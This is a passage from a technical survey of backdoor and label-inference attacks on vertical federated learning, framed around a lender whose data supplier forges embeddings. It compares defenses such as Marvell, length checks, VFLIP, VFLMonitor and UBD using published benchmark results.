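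#### A test with one passive party

Liu and colleagues tested clipping, compression and differential privacy against the triggerless attack and three attacks with triggers: BackSplitVFL, VILLAIN and BadVFL. BackSplitVFL became less successful as clipping increased, while the results for VILLAIN and BadVFL varied. Compression worked against VILLAIN and BackSplitVFL, though apparently only at high rates. Clipping and compression barely affected the triggerless attack, but differential privacy weakened it because the noise left the bottom model with a poorer representation of the labels.

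They suggest that longer training can make up for this noise. But the attacker doesn't decide how long training lasts, and every extra round reveals more about the labels. To keep the same privacy budget over more rounds, the lender would have to add more noise in each.

The bigger problem is that this comparison used a single passive party. Liu and colleagues chose this set-up because some of the trigger attacks were designed for it and because triggers rarely worked with four parties. With one passive party, the triggerless attack always succeeds without a defense, and altering the gradients can change that only if the model stops assigning the attacker's chosen embedding to the target class. With honest partners present, a defense might also make the top model rely less on the payment company and more on the bank. This test could not detect that effect, so it is weak evidence about a lender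 with four data suppliers.

### Hiding the labels

*LADSG* (2025) describes two ways labels leak: through the gradients the attacker receives and through the bottom model it trains. A defense that blocks one may not block the other.

Marvell, introduced in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021), adds noise to the gradients and uses an optimiser to choose the noise distribution, so that a limited amount of noise hides as much as possible about the labels. The researchers measured leakage by AUC, the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random record of one class above a random record of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. On ISIC, a collection of skin images, the AUC was about 1 without protection and about 0.5 at a high noise setting.

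Noise that hides one record's label can still average out over many records. Suppose the true gradient in some direction is 0.1 for every defaulter, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single noisy gradient is then correct only 54% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 defaulters reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 0.03, well below the true value of 0.1. The bottom model learns from many records, so the embeddings that the triggerless attacker uses can separate the classes even if no single gradient reveals a label.

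The confusional autoencoder changes the labels themselves. The lender trains a small network that converts each label into a soft label, which spreads the probability over several classes, and converts predictions back afterwards. "Repaid" might become 40% repaid and 60% defaulted, and "defaulted" the reverse. In a system without a trained top model, a prediction of 50% for each class would then give a borrower who repaid the gradient

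$$(0.5 - 0.4,\; 0.5 - 0.6) = (0.1,\, -0.1).$$

An attacker who looks for the negative element would wrongly conclude that this borrower defaulted.

The 2021 paper on batch label inference found that swapping labels in this way does not stop a backdoor, because the swap affects the attacker's records in the same way as everyone else's. The attack became less successful only as the soft labels of different classes became more alike, a similarity the paper calls confusion. But the lender has to tell the soft labels apart to convert predictions back, so training must still separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. The payment company can then infer labels from its embeddings as usual.

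Labels are also hard to hide from attackers who need no labelled records. Jiang and colleagues found that gradient noise and compression performed poorly against their enumeration attack. Their own defense, a table that maps labels to other labels, helped somewhat.

### Finding and removing what the attacker planted

Other defenses, such as adversarial neuron pruning, look for the backdoor itself. Pruning removes neurons that behave unlike the rest, as neurons involved in a backdoor often do. In VFL, the lender can prune only its own top model. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, that model was a single fully connected layer, which leaves little to prune. If the attacker put its trigger in the features, part of the backdoor may also be in the attacker's bottom model, which the lender cannot prune.

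Anti-backdoor learning looks for poisoned records by their unusually low error early in training, because models tend to learn a trigger faster than ordinary features. It isolates these records and then trains the model to do worse on them, a form of unlearning. If no records are poisoned, the isolated ones belong to borrowers whose outcomes were easy to predict, and unlearning them could only hurt accuracy.

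The lender can also watch how each company's embeddings change from one pass through the data to the next. Liu and colleagues found this effective against all three trigger attacks, again with one passive party. Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence, having scored embeddings by how far their size and distribution departed from those of honest embeddings. The scores separated successful attacks from clean records almost perfectly, with an AUC close to 1. For attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time, the AUC was only about 0.6 to 0.7.

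None of this helps against a triggerless attacker, who plants nothing for the lender to find.

### Results with four passive parties

Liu and colleagues tested Marvell, the autoencoder, pruning and unlearning against the triggerless attack with four passive parties. The table gives success rates for attacks on any record.

| Dataset | No defense | Marvell | Autoencoder | Pruning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
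| MNIST | 93.97% | 80.30% | 86.04% | 89.81% | 91.52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06% | 81.49% | 78.69% | 86.72% | 84.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 77.51% | 84.54% | 84.45% | 84.13% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 80.47% | 88.63% | 90.62% | 88.21% |

Pruning and unlearning made little difference. Marvell was the only defense that lowered the attack's success rate by more than four percentage points on every dataset, but the attack still succeeded at least 77% of the time. The autoencoder helped on the two simpler datasets but not on the photographs. Liu and colleagues suggest that complex data need a more complex bottom model, which contributes more to the prediction and is less affected by this defense.

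Some of these differences may be chance. On CINIC-10, the spread was 13 points without a defense and 19 points under Marvell, so a drop of eight points means little. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the undefended rate on that dataset. In the selective mode, Marvell appeared to help the attacker on Fashion-MNIST, where success rose from 81.22% to 88.45%. The drop of nearly 14 points on MNIST is more convincing because the spreads were 4 and 9 points.

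The paper does not give main task accuracy for these runs, or the amount of noise. Marvell's strength is adjustable, so a lender can't tell from the table whether more noise would have stopped the attack or how much it would have reduced accuracy. Marvell was also built for tasks with two classes, like loan approval, whereas all four datasets here have ten. Criteo, the only two-class dataset in the paper, was not used in this test.

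Liu and colleagues argue that the defenses fail because the attacker and the lender both want a well-trained model. Under-training the model cut the attack's success to about half on the photographs, but a lender would be unlikely to do this for protection. A defense that preserves the model's accuracy will usually leave the attacker with useful embeddings too.

### What stronger label protection would cost

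The lender uses the payment company's embeddings because they help predict repayment. If a defense weakens the link between embeddings and labels too much, those predictions get worse.

*VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this drawback for a range of defenses. The attacker was a single passive party that fine-tuned its trained bottom model on a few labelled records. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10 with VGG13, an image network.

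| Defense | Main task accuracy | Labels inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 73.62% |
| Gradient noise | 90.45% | 73.50% |
| Label differential privacy | 87.24% | 55.91% |
| MID (penalises label information in embeddings) | 85.95% | 26.38% |
| VMask | 90.28% | 15.29% |

Label differential privacy randomises the labels before training. It cost 3.5 points here, but an average of 42.76 points once Tan and colleagues included CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes. Its basic form, randomised response, shows why more classes make it costlier. With $C$ classes, the lender keeps the true label with probability

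$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + C - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. At $\varepsilon = 3$, it keeps about 95% of labels with two classes, 69% with ten and 17% with 100.

Although lending has only two classes, changing a small share of the labels can badly distort the training data because defaults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, changing 5% of the labels would mark about 48 good borrowers as defaulters and leave about 47 real defaulters correctly labeled, so about half of the labeled defaults would be false.

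#### Masking the bottom model

VMask avoids most of this loss by hiding part of the bottom model from the company that runs it. It splits the parameters of selected layers into random shares. For example, it might split a weight of 0.7 into 5.2, held by the company, and −4.5, held by the lender. Neither number alone reveals the weight, but for an input of 2 the two sides get 10.4 and −9, which add up to the correct result of 1.4. To decide which layers to mask, the lender simulates the attack on a copy of the bottom model that it trains on a small dataset of its own. It masks more layers until the simulated attack's accuracy falls below a chosen level.

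VMask's main drawback is that it slows training. Tan and colleagues emphasise that, with a large language model, VMask took only 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, however, one pass through the data took 318.6 seconds, compared with about 14 seconds without protection. Methods that rely fully on cryptography took at least 950 seconds.

VMask would probably do little against embedding replacement. According to VMask's security analysis, the company still sees the input and output of every masked layer, so it can record its embeddings and average them as before. Masking stops the company from fine-tuning a complete bottom model, but the triggerless attack doesn't require this.

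#### Moving layers to the lender

In their later paper on label inference, Liu and colleagues propose moving layers from the bottom models to the top model. With one passive party, moving three layers to the lender's side reduced the accuracy of label inference by clustering from 37.93% to 18.66% on CIFAR-10, and from 72.96% to 20.50% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On MNIST, it fell only from 94.72% to 85.54%. Main task accuracy hardly changed, and moving the layers also made noise, clipping, compression and the autoencoder more effective against label inference.

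They call this a defense with zero overhead but warn that it may expose the passive parties' data. A shorter bottom model processes the features less, so the lender may be able to reconstruct more of them from the embeddings. The passive parties would bear that risk to protect the lender's labels.

The paper did not test the change against embedding replacement. In the triggerless experiments, adding layers to the bottom models made the attack more successful, so removing layers might make it less successful. But the attack succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 even when only about 21% of the inferred labels were correct, so lowering label accuracy to 19% may not make much difference.

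An attacker might not need to infer labels. Even if the lender ran every layer itself and the payment company sent only raw features, the company could replace an applicant's utility payments with those of an employee it knows repaid a loan. The lender's model would process these payments as the applicant's, but without amplification they might not outweigh the data from three honest companies.

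## Defenses that check embeddings at prediction time

The triggerless attacker follows the protocol until it sends a false embedding for a new applicant. Before making a prediction, the lender can check whether that embedding is unusual for the company that sent it, or inconsistent with what the other three companies sent about the same applicant.

### Measuring length

An attacker who multiplies a class centre sends an unusually long vector, so Liu and colleagues propose checking each embedding's length (its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared elements). Once the model has stabilised in training, the lender records the length of the longest embedding from each company. At prediction time, it flags and replaces any embedding longer than that company's recorded maximum.

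They tested the check with four passive parties. The table gives success rates for attacks on any record.

| Dataset | No defense | Length check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.97% | 0.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.06% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 36.47% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 62.78% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the embeddings are. Complex images produce more scattered embeddings, some of them very long, and a single long embedding is enough to raise the limit.

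The paper does not specify what the lender substitutes for a flagged embedding, which matters because the lender cannot compute the true one. It also gives no false-alarm rate, though the rate should be low if new records resemble the training records. When a new embedding comes from the same distribution as the $N$ training embeddings, it is the longest of them all with probability $1/(N+1)$, or about one in 60,000 for MNIST. A lender that starts accepting a new kind of customer could see many more false alarms.

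#### Why replacement alone passes

The check catches amplification but not replacement. By the triangle inequality, the average of several vectors is never longer than their average length. For a class with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_m$,

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert e_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_i \lVert e_i \rVert.$$

A class centre is such an average, so without amplification or noise it always stays within the limit.

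In the example with eight borrowers, the four embeddings in the "repaid" cluster have lengths of about 2.2, 3.2, 4.2 and 5. The longest is borrower D's, which sets the limit at 5. The company used a factor of 3.5 to make the false embedding (10.8, 6.4). Its length is 12.6, so the lender would flag it. The class centre, (3, 2), has a length of 3.6, so a factor of 1.38 would give a length just under 5, and the embedding would pass if the noise did not lengthen it.

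The payment company recorded every embedding it sent, so it can calculate this limit exactly and choose the largest factor that passes the check. Liu and colleagues do not describe an attacker who adapts in this way, so their results may overstate the protection.

The more scattered a class is, the more the attacker can amplify its centre before it is longer than a genuine embedding. Suppose each embedding in a class is the class centre plus a deviation at right angles to it, and the deviation is $k$ times as long as the centre. Each embedding is then $\sqrt{1 + k^2}$ times as long as the centre. With $k = 0.5$, the attacker can amplify the centre by a factor of only 1.12. With $k = 3$, the limit is 3.16, which is above the factor of 3 that Liu and colleagues' rule requires against three honest parties. This would explain why the check works on digits and much less well on photographs. Poor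 label inference may even help the attacker, since a cluster that mixes several classes tends to have a shorter centre.

The replay attack also passes the check, because a stored training embedding cannot be longer than the longest one. An embedding that the company computes honestly from another customer's features passes too. But replacement without amplification is a weak attack when several honest companies have similar influence. In He and Chang's test on CIFAR-10 with four parties, it succeeded about 14% of the time. A length check would therefore be useful to a lender with four comparable suppliers, but it would do little against a bank whose data already dominate the predictions.

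A company that misbehaves during training could raise its own limit by sending one oversized embedding near the end. The lender could set the limit at a percentile instead of the maximum, so that one record would have little effect. But flagging the longest 1% of embeddings from each company would stop about 3.9% of honest applications, assuming the four companies' false alarms are independent.

### Scoring how unusual an embedding is

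BVBench includes a stealthiness score, which ranks an embedding by size among the embeddings that the same party sent in training. Zhao and colleagues measure size by the largest element, ignoring its sign, and write it $r(x)$ for record $x$. The cumulative distribution function, $\mathrm{CDF}$, gives the share of training embeddings whose size is no greater than that. The score is

$$S(x) = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - \mathrm{CDF}(r(x)))\big).$$

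An embedding in the smaller half gets the full score of 1, and one larger than 95% of training embeddings gets 0.1. The table applies the formula to the example, where the largest elements of the eight borrowers' embeddings are 2, 3, 3, 4, 1, 1, 2 and 2.

| Embedding | Largest element | Share of training embeddings no larger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True embedding, (0, 1) | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| Class centre, (3, 2) | 3 | 87.5% | 0.25 |
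| Amplified centre with noise, (10.8, 6.4) | 10.8 | 100% | 0 |

The score has two versions. The oracle version compares a record only with training records of the same class, so the lender needs to know the record's label. The label-free version compares it with all training records, so a lender can use it for a new applicant. The two versions separated attacked records from honest ones about equally well, and their results had a correlation of up to 0.98.

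The AUC was close to 1 for trigger-based attacks that worked and much lower for those that mostly failed. The embeddings that BackSplitVFL altered scored so low that the active party could have picked out the poisoned records during training.

Nobody seems to have computed these scores for the triggerless attack. An embedding amplified by 3 or more would probably stand out on simple data, as it did in the length check. The score should also catch some embeddings that pass that check, because an embedding larger than almost all the others scores low even if it is not the largest. But without amplification, the attacker's embedding could look entirely normal. Averaging many embeddings tends to cancel their extreme elements, so in a real system with hundreds of dimensions, a class centre might score higher than a typical honest embedding. As in attacks with a trigger, a larger change works better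 but is easier to notice.

Even a detector with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose the payment company falsifies 10 of 10,000 applications and the lender investigates every embedding from that company with a score of 0.02 or less. By the definition of the score, about 1% of honest embeddings fall in that range, so the lender would get around 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. It could review 110 applications by hand, but a system that makes predictions without human review would need a better way to handle flagged embeddings.

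### Comparing the parties with one another

Embedding replacement can produce an embedding that looks normal on its own but is unusual in combination with the others. For example, the payment company's embedding may be typical of someone who repays, while the bank's, the shop's and the mobile operator's are typical of someone who defaults. The lender can look for such combinations because it receives all four embeddings. The payment company sees only its own embedding, so it cannot check for them in advance.

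Jing Liu, Chulin Xie and colleagues presented CoPur, an early defense based on this idea, in 2022. It recovers corrupted embeddings using redundancy, the overlap between the parties' information. If three thermometers in a room show 20 degrees and a fourth shows 35, you can tell from the first three that the fourth is wrong and roughly what it should show. The parties' embeddings overlap much less than thermometer readings do, so a defense first has to learn how the embeddings are related.

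#### VFLIP

Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, train a masked autoencoder to learn these relationships. This is a network that fills in hidden parts of its input. For the lender, the method works as follows:

1. After joint training, the lender takes all the embeddings from the last pass through the data. It trains the autoencoder to predict one company's embedding from the other three together, and also from each of the others alone.
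2. For a new applicant, it predicts the payment company's embedding three times, from the bank's, the shop's and the mobile operator's. It measures how far each prediction is from the embedding it received.
3. Each distance above a limit counts as a vote against the payment company. The limit is the average distance in training plus $\rho$ standard deviations, with $\rho$ set to 2 in most experiments.
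4. It repeats this for the other companies and removes any embedding with votes from more than half of all the companies.
5. It feeds the remaining embeddings to the autoencoder, which reconstructs all four. The top model makes its prediction from the reconstructions.

If $h_i$ is the embedding from company $i$ and $\hat{h}_{j\to i}$ is the prediction of it from company $j$, the distance in the second step is

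$$s_{j\to i} = \lVert \hat{h}_{j\to i} - h_i \rVert.$$

With four companies, VFLIP removes an embedding only if all three other companies vote to remove it. With two companies, only one vote is possible but the rule requires more than one, so VFLIP can never flag either company.

The fifth step affects honest applicants too, because the top model always receives reconstructions. This can weaken a small trigger that the vote missed, but it also discards some genuine information and lowers accuracy.

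The table shows results with four parties, one of them an attacker who knew the training labels. Bank Marketing is a two-class financial dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR without defense | ASR with VFLIP | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadVFL* | 97.50% | 5.52% | 76.85% | 75.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | VILLAIN | 99.84% | 2.79% | 75.46% | 73.86% |
| NUS-WIDE | BadVFL* | 99.99% | 12.45% | 82.79% | 79.93% |
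| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100.00% | 6.30% | 82.44% | 80.51% |
| Bank Marketing | BadVFL* | 92.14% | 12.54% | 93.50% | 91.75% |
| Bank Marketing | VILLAIN | 99.98% | 9.43% | 93.73% | 90.94% |

VFLIP also remained effective against three colluding attackers among eight parties, though the attack success rate on Bank Marketing rose to about 17%. With this many parties, VFLIP needs five votes to remove an attacker's embedding. Only five parties are honest, so all of them have to vote against the attacker unless the other attackers do too.

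#### Whether VFLIP would catch a triggerless attack

Cho and colleagues designed VFLIP for trigger-based attacks in VFL, where the attacker can plant its trigger only on records that already have the target label but later uses it on records from other classes. The autoencoder was never trained on the trigger combined with the other parties' embeddings for those classes, so its prediction is far from the attacker's embedding.

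A triggerless attack creates a similar mismatch. Suppose the lender predicts from the bank's embedding that the payment company should send about (−1, −1), the class centre for "defaulted". If the company instead sends (3, 2), the unamplified centre for "repaid", the distance between the predicted and received embeddings is 5. A length check would pass this embedding, but VFLIP might flag it.

The check might also flag honest embeddings. Borrower D paid every utility bill on time and still defaulted, so the payment company's honest embedding for D is (4, 3). If the bank's data correctly suggested a default, the distance would be 6.4, and this embedding would look more suspicious than the forged one.

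Zhao and colleagues object that every VFL-specific defense they reviewed relies, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings, which the active party cannot be sure of having. This objection matters less for the triggerless attack because the attacker trains honestly, so all the training embeddings are clean unless another party misbehaves. VFLIP benefits from this even though the lender does not know it. Cho and colleagues had in any case trained their autoencoder on poisoned data, and report stable results as they raised the attacker's poisoning budget from 10% to 90%.

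An attacker who knows about VFLIP could interfere with its training data. Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who, in the last training pass, also put the trigger on some records from other classes, so that the autoencoder would learn to treat the combination as normal. VFLIP then stopped slightly fewer attacks, but the trigger became much less effective because the top model was learning to ignore it. A triggerless attacker has no trigger to weaken, so it might be able to confuse the autoencoder with less damage to its own attack by sending "repaid" embeddings for some likely defaulters in the last pass. The top model would still learn to rely somewhat less on the attacker's embeddings, and the attacker would no longer be honest in training. Nobody appears to have tested this.

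#### VFLMonitor, GBD and UBD

VFLMonitor (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defends against attacks like those of Qiu and colleagues, in which one party hijacks the prediction. This makes it the closest of these defenses to what a lender would need against a triggerless attack. It uses each party's embedding to list the $k$ most likely classes, then compares the lists to detect an attack. For example, one party's list for a picture might be "ship" and "truck" while the others' all contain "dog" and "cat".

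Zhao and colleagues found that $k$ strongly affects both the share of attacks VFLMonitor catches and its false alarms, and that the best value differs between datasets. Lending decisions have only two classes, approval and refusal, so $k$ can only be 1 or 2. With $k = 2$, every list contains both classes, so the lists carry no information. That leaves $k = 1$, where each company in effect votes for approval or refusal, and honest companies will often disagree.

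GBD, which Yuan, Li and colleagues also published in 2025, is a general detector of backdoors at prediction time. Zhao and colleagues include it in their comparison, described below.

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UBD, which repairs the top model after training instead of checking each new embedding. For each class, the lender divides the embeddings of correctly classified training records into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster as possibly poisoned and estimates the trigger as the difference between that cluster's average and the average of known clean records in the same class. It then adds this estimate to clean records from other classes. The class that the model predicts most often for these altered records is the suspected target, and the lender retrains the top model to classify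 records correctly even when the estimated trigger is present.

With two participants on CIFAR-10, UBD reduced the VILLAIN attack's success rate from 99.82% to 1.35% and left accuracy almost unchanged. UBD needs a set of clean embeddings 5% the size of the training data, which Chen and colleagues took from the training set for validation. A real lender has reliable labels for such records, but it gets their embeddings from the companies it is trying to check.

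After honest training, UBD would have no trigger to find. The smaller cluster of borrowers who repaid might be people with unusually high energy bills, in which case the retraining would train the top model to ignore a real difference between customers. The retraining would not limit the length of an embedding or compare one company with another.

### How the defenses did in BVBench

BVBench tests these four defenses and four generic ones. Besides ASR and MTA, Zhao and colleagues report utility recovery (UR), the defended model's macro-averaged F1 score on attacked records. UR measures whether the model gives the correct answer, not merely whether it avoids the attacker's answer. A perfect defense would raise UR to the level of MTA.

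The table shows results for the two datasets that most resemble lending, averaged over all nine attacks and all target classes. An attack that changes nothing would score about 33% on three-class Vehicle and 50% on two-class NUS-WIDE.

| Defense | Vehicle: MTA | Vehicle: ASR | Vehicle: UR | NUS-WIDE: MTA | NUS-WIDE: ASR | NUS-WIDE: UR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.70 | 73.68% | 35.66 | 78.08 | 82.80% | 49.36 |
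| VFLIP | 22.44 | 33.62% | 21.30 | 41.94 | 50.00% | 41.94 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.52 | 29.03% | 31.79 | 76.74 | 60.11% | 73.24 |
| UBD | 83.13 | 72.05% | 31.56 | 76.86 | 72.46% | 59.03 |
| GBD | 81.10 | 37.61% | 32.06 | 74.02 | 71.76% | 47.85 |
| Gradient pruning | 84.69 | 67.31% | 39.68 | 78.71 | 79.07% | 53.22 |
| Gradient noise | 82.71 | 57.22% | 53.69 | 75.93 | 54.42% | 71.56 |
| Embedding normalisation | 84.66 | 73.75% | 42.50 | 76.73 | 54.02% | 68.31 |
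| Embedding dropout | 84.57 | 75.41% | 41.99 | 78.65 | 78.42% | 54.84 |

On Vehicle, VFLMonitor cut the success rate from 73.68% to 29.03%, but UR also fell from 35.66 to 31.79, meaning the model classified attacked records slightly worse than with no defense. VFLMonitor also reduced MTA by 21 points. GBD kept MTA high and roughly halved the success rate, but it too left UR below the undefended level.

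Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defense preserved accuracy, stopped attacks and recovered correct predictions across the datasets, but the results on NUS-WIDE were better than this suggests. VFLMonitor's UR there was within four points of its MTA, and gradient noise and embedding normalisation brought the attack success rate close to the no-effect level with little loss of accuracy. NUS-WIDE has two classes and five parties, much like the lender's system, though the lender's results may not be as good.

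If embedding normalisation rescales every embedding to the same length, as the name usually implies, it makes the triggerless attack's amplification useless. It helped considerably on NUS-WIDE but made no difference on Vehicle, where there are only two parties and attackers may have had less need for a large embedding.

#### VFLIP's collapse

VFLIP achieved the largest reduction in success rate on 18-class KUHAR, from 20.48% to 6.18%, but reduced MTA from 62.81 to 0.31. A model that bad may simply be giving the same answer for every record. Such a model gets no credit for the other classes, and if its one answer is correct for a share $p$ of the records, its MTA is

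$$\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The ASR then averages $1/C$ over all targets, as it does with a trigger that sends every record to one class. On KUHAR, this average is 5.56%, close to the measured 6.18%.

The evidence is stronger on NUS-WIDE, where the average ASR was exactly 50% and MTA and UR were both 41.94. These figures are consistent with a model that always predicts the same class, one containing about 72% of the records. In that case, VFLIP would have stopped attackers from influencing the prediction only by preventing every participant from doing so.

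This would also explain a result on Satellite, where VFLIP reduced the attack's success rate to below 10% for three classes but raised it for the largest one. Gradient noise and embedding normalisation showed a similar pattern on that dataset. Such a defense would protect a lender poorly, because the class the payment company wants is normally the largest.

Cho and colleagues lost only two or three points of accuracy on their version of NUS-WIDE, which had five classes and was split among four parties, so the collapse may come from the way BVBench runs VFLIP. Zhao and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 settings to every dataset, and an autoencoder poorly suited to the embeddings would damage every prediction. They also seem to have changed Cho's voting rule or measured detection directly from the distances, because they report that VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, which has two parties,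 and Cho's rule could not flag anyone with so few. Detection was poor on PTB-XL, which has three parties.

#### Several attackers

Zhao and colleagues also tested the defenses against two attackers at once. When both attackers targeted the same class, most defenses left the attack success rate close to what it was without a defense. When they targeted different classes, a defense sometimes suppressed one attacker and helped the other. Defenses that compare companies with one another are vulnerable to collusion because two companies can send embeddings that agree.

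### The need for overlap

Checking one company's embedding against another's depends on overlap in their information, but the lender includes each company for the information the others lack. If the lender could predict the payment company's embedding perfectly from the bank's, it could detect every false embedding but would have no reason to pay for the payment company's data.

A simplified case shows how much more an attacker can change its embedding as the overlap shrinks. Suppose the payment company sends a single number that has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $c$ with the best prediction from the other companies. The typical gap between the prediction and an honest embedding is then $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. If the lender flags gaps larger than twice that size, the attacker can move its number by the following amounts without being flagged.

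| Correlation with the other companies | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.91 |
| 0 | 2.00 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the other companies' data restrict the attacker hardly more than a check on its own past embeddings would.

The conflict is only partial. Joint training adjusts every bottom model to the same labels, so the companies' embeddings may overlap considerably even if their raw features do not. A modest amount of independent information can also be worth paying for. But the payment company adds the most for applicants about whom it honestly disagrees with the other companies, and a cross-party check treats those cases as suspicious.

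Most of the favourable tests avoid this problem. When researchers cut a picture into pieces and give one to each party, the pieces show the same object, and neighbouring pieces have similar colours and edges. A bank balance and a gas bill are less closely related. VFLIP's result on Bank Marketing is more relevant, but the researchers split one dataset among simulated parties.

Overlap between two companies' information can reveal a disagreement, but Qiu and colleagues point out that if one of the two is malicious, nobody can tell whose features indicate the correct class. They compare this to the Byzantine Generals Problem, a computer science puzzle about reaching agreement when some participants lie. Its solution requires more than three times as many generals as traitors, so four generals can tolerate one traitor. The comparison is loose because the generals all receive the same order and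 need only agree on it, whereas companies in VFL hold different information and the lender needs the correct answer.

A lender with reliable data of its own has a better chance of detecting a manipulated embedding, because it could compare each company's embedding with facts from the application form. This would give it a third source even with only two suppliers. Cho and colleagues note that VFLIP can also work when the active party has features and a bottom model, though they did not test that case. The lender in the running example cannot make such a comparison because it has only labels, and it has none for a new applicant.
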